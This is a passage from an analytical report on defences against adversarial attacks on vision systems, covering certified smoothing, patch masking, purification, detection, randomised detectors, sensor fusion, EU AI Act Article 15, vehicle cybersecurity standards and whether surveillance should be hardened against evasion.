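| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | not given |

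The middle two rows come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). Both methods remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying each copy. Low noise can't certify large radii and high noise causes more errors, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. It beats earlier methods that also adapt the noise, but a fixed level of 0.5 does slightly better up to a radius of 1.5 and fails only beyond that. In the paper's timing test, with 10,000 copies, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

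Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report the best results of the four. They noticed that the denoiser misjudges the noise and so slightly distorts the images it passes to the classifier. They use a procedure much like PGD to find the noise that causes the most confusing distortion, then train the classifier on the distorted images.

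*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that speeds up certification nearly tenfold and achieves much higher certified accuracy. But the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so its certificates may be only as reliable as that approximation.

The certified radii in the table are all far smaller than the changes real attacks make. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, gives an L2 distance of 6.1. A sticker that covers 1 percent of the picture and changes those pixels by 200 brightness levels gives a distance of about 30.

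A certified label can also be wrong, because a certificate proves only that nearby images get the same label. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which targets certified defences. It makes changes that are larger than the certified radius but hard to notice, producing an image with a wrong label and a valid certificate. An attacker can also cause a tied vote, which makes the classifier abstain. When a car is approaching a stop sign, abstaining may be as bad as mislabelling the sign.

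### Masks against patches

Certified patch defences protect against patch attacks, which smoothing can't. PatchCleanser (2022), a defence for image classifiers, slides a mask across the image and classifies each masked copy. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers any patch of the expected size. If there are 36 mask positions, for example, and all 36 copies get the same label, that label is the answer. If some copies disagree with the majority, the software adds a second mask to each of those copies, again in all 36 positions. If one of them keeps its label under every second mask, that label is the answer. Otherwise, the answer is the majority label.

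If the classifier labels a picture correctly under every pair of masks, the guarantee holds whatever an attacker puts in the patch. One of the first masks covers the patch completely, so the copy with that mask gets the right label and keeps it when any second mask is added. If another copy gets the wrong label, one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right one. Several stickers spread across a sign, like those in the 2017 experiments, would require a more elaborate set of masks.

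ObjectSeeker applies masking to object detectors. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, found that it barely affected a YOLO detector's accuracy on ordinary images but made detection take 96.6 times as long. On the small vehicle computer they used, each frame took about 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. ObjectSeeker also gave little protection when the patch lay on the object. One attack on stop signs succeeded on 65.1 percent of images with ObjectSeeker and 72.8 percent without it. For a patch in a fixed position on a car, the rate was 91.3 percent either way. A mask that covers such a patch also covers much of the object, leaving little for the detector to recognise.

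### Cleaning the image

Purification methods are designed to remove an attack before the image reaches the model. Some look for patches. One of these, SAC, blanks out suspicious regions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of a square patch on people from 58.7 to 12.4 percent, but that of a rectangular patch only from 68.5 to 63.5 percent. Another method smooths out areas with sharp contrasts. It helped against several patches, but a smooth-textured one succeeded slightly more often with the defence than without it. These methods rely on assumptions about what a patch looks like, so an attacker who knows the assumptions can design a patch that violates them.

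Defences that clean the image with a diffusion model rely on fewer assumptions. They add enough noise to drown out the adversarial change, then use the model to turn the noisy image back into a realistic one. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases details of the sign. This approach did well in Chen and colleagues' driving tests, but those apparently didn't include an attacker who also targets the cleaning step.

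Diffusion cleaning presents an informed attacker with randomness and a long chain of computations, two obstacles that Athalye and colleagues had learned to get around. One of the defences they broke in 2018 also purified images with a generative model, and its accuracy fell to 9 percent. DiffHammer, a 2024 attack that *Auto-ART* cites, led its inventors to question the robustness of diffusion cleaning. They pointed out that the usual test gives the attacker only one attempt, although a random defence that withstands one attempt may fail on the next. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

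Randomised defences have a serious weakness at a face-recognition door, where an impostor can try again if the first attempt fails. The weakness is also serious when an attacker tries to make a car detect a sign that isn't there, if the car remembers signs it has detected. Randomness does make it harder to hide a real sign from such a car.

### Detecting the attack

A system can also detect attacks and raise an alarm without altering the image. After testing attacks on driving agents, Sahu and colleagues introduced a small network, AD², that compares three overlapping camera views with one another and with the previous set of frames. It classifies each set of images as normal, blurred, striped or containing ghost objects. In simulation, it labelled all 4,450 test cases correctly, taking only 0.16 milliseconds per case.

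The perfect score applies to the three kinds of attack on which Sahu and colleagues trained the detector. They also tried methods that look for anything unusual without having seen examples of an attack, which caught the blur but missed every ghost object. The attackers in the study didn't know about AD². Sahu and colleagues argue that adapting to it would take extremely precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. This argument is plausible for the blur and the stripes, but less so for ghost objects that an attacker adds digitally. Detectors have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them, since Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten in 2017.

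A printed sticker would probably pass AD²'s consistency check. It is a real object, so it looks the same from overlapping cameras and stays in place from one frame to the next. This kind of check is better suited to detecting attacks on the camera or its signal.

The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal cases, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17 percent, or up to two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. The car also needs a safe response to an alarm, because if it stops, an attacker can halt traffic by setting off the detector.

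### Changing the model while driving

AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, is designed to keep an attacker from knowing which model to attack. A small network turns random numbers into slight changes to a detector's weights, producing up to ten new detectors for every frame. The same random numbers determine how the software shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image, and each detector has learned to read images shuffled in its own way. A patch that fools one detector may therefore fail against the others. Wu and colleagues trained the system only on ordinary images.

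When ten detectors run all the time, each frame takes 13 times as long as with one, and the vehicle computer processes only 5.4 frames a second. A lighter version normally runs only the original detector and a tracker, which adds 3 percent to the time per frame. If a tracked object suddenly disappears and stays missing for about three frames, the software starts generating new detectors until one of them finds it again.

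Wu and colleagues compared the continuous version with a detector they had adversarially trained on patches on stop signs. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks on each kind of object. An attack counts as successful here if it hides the object, changes its label or misplaces its box.

| Attacked object | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
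| Stop signs (four attacks) | 66% | 16% | 19% |
| People (two attacks) | 64% | 66% | 13% |
| Traffic lights (two attacks) | 59% | 36% | 15% |
| Cars (two attacks) | 89% | 56% | 27% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than the other defence on the kinds of objects it was trained to protect, but much worse on the others, especially people. Both defences lowered the score on ordinary images by about two points out of 100. A developer could train on patches for every kind of object, but Wu and colleagues didn't test a detector trained that way.

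In outdoor tests with a printed patch on a stop sign, the continuous version reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.5 percent, and the version that needs less computation reduced it to 5.8 percent. The benefit was smaller in recordings from a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. A patch that fooled the undefended detector in 75.9 percent of frames still succeeded in 31.0 percent against the continuous version and 34.5 percent against the other.

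Wu and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, which few other defences have had. The simulated car braked after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period. Without a defence, it missed more than half its stops at 40 km/h, even with a slightly weaker patch than in the main test. With either version of AdROD, it missed none at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car occasionally missed a stop with the version that needs less computation, because it had too little time to start tracking the sign before the sign disappeared. The patch in this test was not designed against AdROD.

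The highest success rate for patches designed against AdROD was 25.7 percent, up from 19.5 percent for an ordinary patch, but these attacks were probably too weak. Using ten generated detectors instead of two to design the patch lowered its success rate to 15.3 percent, and the patch then hardly worked on the undefended detector either. Giving the attacker more information about the system didn't help, even though it can't weaken the best possible attack, since an attacker can always ignore it. These results suggest that the search for a good patch was failing, the kind of problem that made earlier random defences look strong. Until independent researchers attack AdROD, 25.7 percent is only a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

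AdROD doesn't address appearing attacks at all. Its cheaper version starts only when an object disappears.

### A second sensor

Cars can combine cameras with lidar or radar. A sticker changes the colour of a surface but hardly affects its distance, so lidar or radar should still detect the object. The protection depends on how the software combines the sensor readings. Suppose an attack, whether it hides an object or creates a false one, fools the camera 60 percent of the time and the lidar 20 percent, independently.

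| Rule for accepting an object | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports it | 12% | 68% |
| Both sensors report it | 68% | 12% |

A simple rule therefore makes one kind of attack harder and the other easier. Engineers can partly avoid this by weighting the sensors differently for each kind of object. Some networks learn to combine sensors instead of following an explicit rule. Sahu and colleagues attacked two driving agents of this kind, and both drove worse even though their lidar was intact.

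The two sensors may also fail together. An object's shape affects both how it looks to a camera and where it reflects laser pulses. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 paper by Cao, Wang and colleagues, used this to design 3D-printed obstacles that driving software failed to detect with either sensor. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' striped patterns also misled a model that combines stereo cameras with lidar. Attackers can also target lidar directly by injecting false points into its measurements.

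A second sensor helps less with stop signs than with pedestrians. Lidar can detect a flat plate on a pole, but the instruction is in the sign's colour and lettering. An up-to-date map of stop sign locations is a better backup.

### Combining defences

The defences differ so much in what they protect against that a ranking would mean little.

| Defence | Threat covered | Guarantee | Added delay | Evidence against adaptive attacks |
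|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Changes similar to those in training | None | None | Many independent tests; partial robustness remains |
| Randomised smoothing | Small total change to the image | Yes, with a small chance of error | 0.15 seconds to predict; seconds to minutes to certify | Proof covers every attack within the radius |
| Certified masking | One patch of limited size | Yes, for images that pass the mask test | About 1.4 seconds for ObjectSeeker | Proof covers every such patch; weak when the patch lies on the object |
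| Diffusion cleaning | Changes that noise can drown out | None | One to two seconds | Doubtful under stronger attacks |
| AD² | Disturbed camera images of known types | None | 0.16 milliseconds | None |
| AdROD | Attacks on the detection of real objects | None | 3 percent to 13 times the normal time | Tests by its inventors only |
| Second sensor | Attacks on one sensor | None | Little, if the car already has it | Some objects fool both sensors |

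Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with another component were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added component interferes with the attack that generates the training examples, the model trains on weak examples and doesn't learn to resist strong ones. The developer may not notice, because the model does well when tested with the same weakened attack.

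Randomised smoothing combines well with adversarial training. Hedayatnia and colleagues describe earlier work that raised certified accuracy by training the underlying classifier on adversarial examples made against the smoothed one. Their own search for the most confusing noise is a variation on this idea. In both cases the proof applies however the developer trains the classifier, so a mistake in training may lower certified accuracy but can't invalidate the guarantee.

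Some attack detectors also benefit from adversarial training, such as those that rely on a classifier's margins. AdROD could in principle start from an adversarially trained detector, and might then do better on both familiar and unfamiliar patches. But its random changes could weaken the attack used in training, and nobody has reported testing the combination.

Maps, sign memory and extra sensors are easier to add because they work outside the vision model and don't interfere with its training. To evaluate such a combination, a tester would have to design the attack against the detector, the memory and the map together.

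## What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers adversarial examples. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes remote face recognition and the safety components of many products. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. National authorities can fine a large provider that fails in its duties up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

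### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the exact wording in full. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that come from a system's surroundings. Having a backup is one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit a vulnerability to change their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

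The Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is close to Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition. It sets no limit ε on the size of the change and doesn't require the change to be hard for a person to notice. Stickers on a sign and metal pieces in a suitcase therefore count, and a printed mask of someone else's face probably does too. A provider that tested its model only against changes of 8/255 per pixel would cover a small part of what this paragraph of the Act describes.

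Detecting an attack and responding to it both count as measures, so a provider could use an attack detector, a second sensor or a human check instead of adversarial training. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a provider argue that attacks on its product are too rare to justify a particular measure. An authority could reply that the opening sentence of paragraph 5 requires resilience without that qualification. No court has chosen between these readings, because the duty does not apply yet.

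Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires both accuracy and robustness, but adversarial training usually improves robustness while lowering accuracy on clean inputs. The Act sets no rule for balancing the two. A provider could therefore cite the paragraph to reject adversarial training that would lower clean accuracy by several points, and a critic could cite it to argue for the training. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. But the Act does not specify which attack to test against, so one provider could report accuracy under AutoAttack and another could report accuracy under random noise.

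Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, which could narrow that gap. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the provisions and offer their analysis to help people draft standards and benchmarks. Terminology causes some of the confusion, because machine-learning researchers speak of adversarial and non-adversarial robustness, while the Act deals with attacks under cybersecurity.

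### Dates and gaps

Article 15 was originally due to apply to listed high-risk uses from August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, therefore moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It left the wording of Article 15 alone. How the article reaches a vision system depends on what the system is for:

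| Vision system | Does Article 15 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that identify people at a distance by their faces | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Face check that only confirms a claimed identity | Not under the heading for biometrics | – |
| Camera that detects people without identifying them | Usually not | – |
| Safety component of a lift, if the lift needs outside assessment | Yes, as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
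| Safety component of an industrial machine | Through new machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a car | Only through future vehicle rules | No date |
| Airport baggage scanner | Only through future aviation-security rules | No date |

The gap for identity checks is odd, because criminals attack these systems more than any other kind of vision system on record. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service used by American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of others, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. The Act leaves identity checks off its biometrics list because they threaten privacy less than identifying strangers in a crowd does. That justifies lighter privacy rules, but the level of privacy risk doesn't affect how often people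 try to fool the checks.

If a provider has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A shopping centre's existing face recognition system could therefore stay outside Article 15 indefinitely. The rule might discourage providers from retraining a model to resist attacks, since it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change and end the exemption.

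Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. The amendment also confirms that these systems count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they meet that law's essential requirements and the manufacturer's declaration covers those requirements. The requirements cover general software security, such as access control and updates. Under a recital in the AI Act, the accompanying risk assessment should consider adversarial attacks, but recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties. A careless assessor could therefore approve a camera with strong passwords even though a printed patch can defeat its detector.

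### How little of the Act reaches cars

Car makers must get approval for each type of vehicle before they can sell it in the EU, and legislators did not want to add a second approval system. The only parts of the amended Act that apply to AI in vehicles are the rule that classifies it as high-risk, a provision on road testing, and a group of closing articles, so Article 15 does not apply.

According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes new detailed rules on AI safety components under the EU's vehicle-safety regulation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* shows the same wording for the type-approval law. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission, not manufacturers. According to the amendment's preamble, vehicle law is expected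 to adopt matching requirements "in due course". For industrial machinery, by contrast, the Commission must have such rules in force by 2 August 2028.

The provision also covers only safety components. The amended Act excludes software used solely for convenience or for assistance unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger someone. Automatic braking for stop signs clearly qualifies. A dashboard icon that repeats the speed limit is a harder case, and the tests on four commercial cars measured only what the cars displayed.

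### Deliberate and accidental failure in vehicle standards

Vehicle rules treat security and safety as separate subjects, and an altered road sign belongs partly to each.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the security requirements. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) first adopted it in 2020, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks, from development until after the sale. For each type of vehicle, it must assess the risks exhaustively, deal with those it finds, test its security measures and watch for attacks.

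It is debatable whether a stickered sign counts as a cyber risk. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car. An annex lists examples of threats, mostly attacks on servers, wireless links, software updates and stored data. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. By analogy, a light pulsed at a camera lens fits this entry well. A sticker fits less well because it changes the scene, which the sensor still records correctly.

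Manufacturers commonly use *ISO/SAE 21434* (2021), a standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, to show that they meet the regulation. Under the standard, they rate the severity and feasibility of each attack and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. They can then avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. One way to rate feasibility is to consider the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attacker would need. The attack on the car labelled C2, for example, needed only free software, a printer and access to a roadside, although designing such a pattern still takes some skill. The result of such an attack could be severe, because a car that misses a stop sign can kill someone.

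Under this method, a manufacturer assesses attacks without considering whether anyone wants to carry them out. The method therefore doesn't depend on the premise about motive, which is the weakest in the case for defence. The manufacturer can't dismiss an attack merely because the incident databases contain no examples, but it can still accept the risk if it records its reasons.

*ISO 21448* (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning harm that occurs when nothing in the car has broken. A camera blinded by low sun is a typical case. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and find the unknown ones through testing. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not security threats, which are covered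 by *ISO/SAE 21434*.

The division between safety and security works badly for perception. A striped fence that makes a stereo camera misjudge distance is a safety problem, but the same stripes projected by an attacker are a security problem. The software weakness is the same in both cases, and so is the remedy that Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose. If a company's safety team assumes that the security team handles odd patterns, and the security team looks only at networks and computers, neither team will test for them.

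*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) is the newest of these documents and the only one written specifically for AI in road vehicles. It addresses errors in a model's output whether or not any hardware is faulty. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the model, which can include robustness, show that their training and test data suit those requirements, and use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document is a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of ISO document with less authority than a full standard. None of the three documents is law in itself.

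### The new rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals adopted them as UN Regulation 185. An identical set exists under a second treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. That treaty requires countries that vote for the rules to consider adopting them into national law, but not to adopt them. The secretary of the responsible working group expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

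The January draft's central test is that an automated car must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This comparison is especially relevant to adversarial examples because, by definition, a person still judges them correctly. A careful driver stops at a stickered stop sign, so a car that runs it has done worse than that driver. If someone puts a bag over the sign, the careful driver may miss it too. The test therefore gives manufacturers a reason to take subtle attacks more seriously than crude ones, although the record of real attackers suggests the opposite priority. But the test covers driving as a whole, so one failure at an altered sign would not settle whether a car meets it.

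Manufacturers will not have to pass a fixed test of robustness. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* explains that the rules rely less on strict pass marks than on safety management, on-road monitoring and a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. An approval authority could ask for evidence about altered signs, but it would have to do so on its own initiative. Guidance on what evidence to provide was still a draft when the working group scheduled it for its September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

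Monitoring could eventually fill the gap in the incident records if manufacturers report the right events. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to make them report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. The earlier wording covered only units that an attacker had already compromised. The proposal also deletes a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. A sticker on a road sign still might not count as a threat to the control unit, because the unit works normally and receives an accurate image of the altered sign. Manufacturers would presumably report a resulting crash as a safety event, with nothing to suggest an attack.

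### No prescribed method, and NIST's view of the candidates

None of these laws and standards prescribes adversarial training or sets a minimum robust accuracy. They require manufacturers to assess risks, take suitable measures and keep evidence. A required minimum would be easy to get wrong, though its absence is frustrating for buyers who want a number. If the EU required, say, 60 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a manufacturer could meet the target on small images and still sell a detector that a printed patch defeats. MeanSparse's apparent record on RobustBench disappeared under a stronger attack, which shows that a fixed test can reward models that are less robust than they appear.

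In the United States, the most detailed official assessment of the defences is Vassilev and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2025. It is voluntary guidance and states that it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. It also does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. A court or regulator might still consult it when deciding what a reasonable developer should have known.

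Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences. They note that adversarial training makes a model more resilient when it uses stronger attacks, and gives the model features that people can interpret more easily. Besides its familiar drawbacks, they warn that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation for models that combine several kinds of input, because there are more combinations to attack. This is a concern for cars that combine cameras with lidar or radar. Greater robustness can also reduce fairness, which is a serious problem in face recognition, where a loss of accuracy may fall mainly on one group of people.

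Randomised smoothing scales to large collections such as ImageNet, but its guarantees usually hold for only some of the images tested.

Formal verification tries to prove that no change in the perturbation set can alter a network's answer. One approach tracks the range of values each unit can take. If a pixel may lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the software calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit in the first layer, then does the same for every later layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for everything else, the proof is complete. But the calculated ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose two units both output the value of the same pixel, which may be anything from 0 to 1. Their difference is always zero, but software that uses only the two ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1 for it. Such errors add up from layer to layer, so the method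 may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

Another approach is to use formal methods, which check a network by exact reasoning. Many networks consist of units that are either switched off or pass their input through. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these without examining them, but they still handle only small networks. Vassilev and colleagues observe that other industries use formal methods mainly where regulations require them, and that the cost has kept them from spreading further. It would not yet be reasonable to require them for a detector with tens of millions of parameters.

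They conclude that building models that both resist evasion and stay accurate remains an open problem. They advise organisations to decide which properties matter most for a given use and to consider safeguards beyond testing the model. They also warn that storing a model's numbers at lower precision, which developers often do so that it runs on small computers, can make it less robust. A car manufacturer that compresses a robust model in this way should therefore repeat the attacks on the compressed version.

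The report's account of the threat calls for more caution than its account of the defences. Its introduction lists cars swerving into oncoming lanes among the well-known effects of adversarial images, but omits that the known cases are demonstrations by researchers.

### Whether surveillance should be hard to fool

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", whatever their motives. Once the rules apply, the provider of a lawful police face recognition system will have to consider both burglars and protesters who wear patterned shirts to evade it.

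In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney, Schneier and Kumar (2020) argue that defending a machine learning system against attack is a political choice as well as a technical one. Attacks and defences open or close options for the people a system watches, and a defence can help a government suppress dissent. Some attacks reveal whether a model learned from a particular person's data, so a defence that blocks them also makes it harder for researchers to investigate how a company built its system. For guidance, they look to efforts to make sellers of commercial spyware respect human rights.

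Supporters of robust security systems can point out that anyone can use evasion. A published pattern that hides a dissident from a watchlist also hides a violent stalker, and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to hide a knife from an airport scanner. Robustness can also protect the people under surveillance. An attacker who tricks the software into mistaking them for someone else may cause the police to stop an innocent person, and protesters don't need to impersonate anyone to stay anonymous. In principle, a developer could train a face recognition model to resist impersonation but not evasion, though resistance to one would probably bring some resistance to the other.

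The case against hardening police vision systems rests on what happens when legal protections fail. A person who can't vote out a government or sue its police may have few ways to attend a demonstration unrecognised besides wearing an adversarial pattern. Germany and other countries restrict face coverings at demonstrations, so a pattern that leaves the face visible may be the only legal option. But there is little evidence that such patterns work on police systems, so hardening those systems may take away less freedom than opponents assume. Someone who relies on a pattern that doesn't work could be worse off than someone who stays at home.

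A third position is that society should decide whether the law allows a camera to identify people at all before deciding how well it should resist attack. The AI Act partly follows this order. Since February 2025 it has banned police from identifying people in public by their faces in real time, with exceptions such as searching for abducted people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Its list of high-risk biometric uses includes only those that the law permits. On this view, an illegal system should be switched off, and making it robust would only entrench its use.

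This is the most convincing of the three positions where courts are independent and can enforce their rulings. It is weakest under repressive governments, where dissidents most need help, because those governments can make their own surveillance legal. Permitted uses can also change after installation. A city might buy robust cameras to find missing children and years later use them to identify strikers, and the cameras would still be robust. Albert and colleagues' comparison with spyware is useful here because it shifts attention from the law governing the user to the seller's responsibility for choosing customers.

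Sellers can't fully control where the technique goes, however, because cars and surveillance cameras use the same kinds of person detector. Researchers developed PBCAT on pedestrian photographs, and anyone who obtains a detector trained that way can connect it to a street camera. Keeping such work secret would also harm people, because a shirt that hides its wearer from police cameras may also keep cars from detecting them, as the collisions in Wang and colleagues' simulation suggest.
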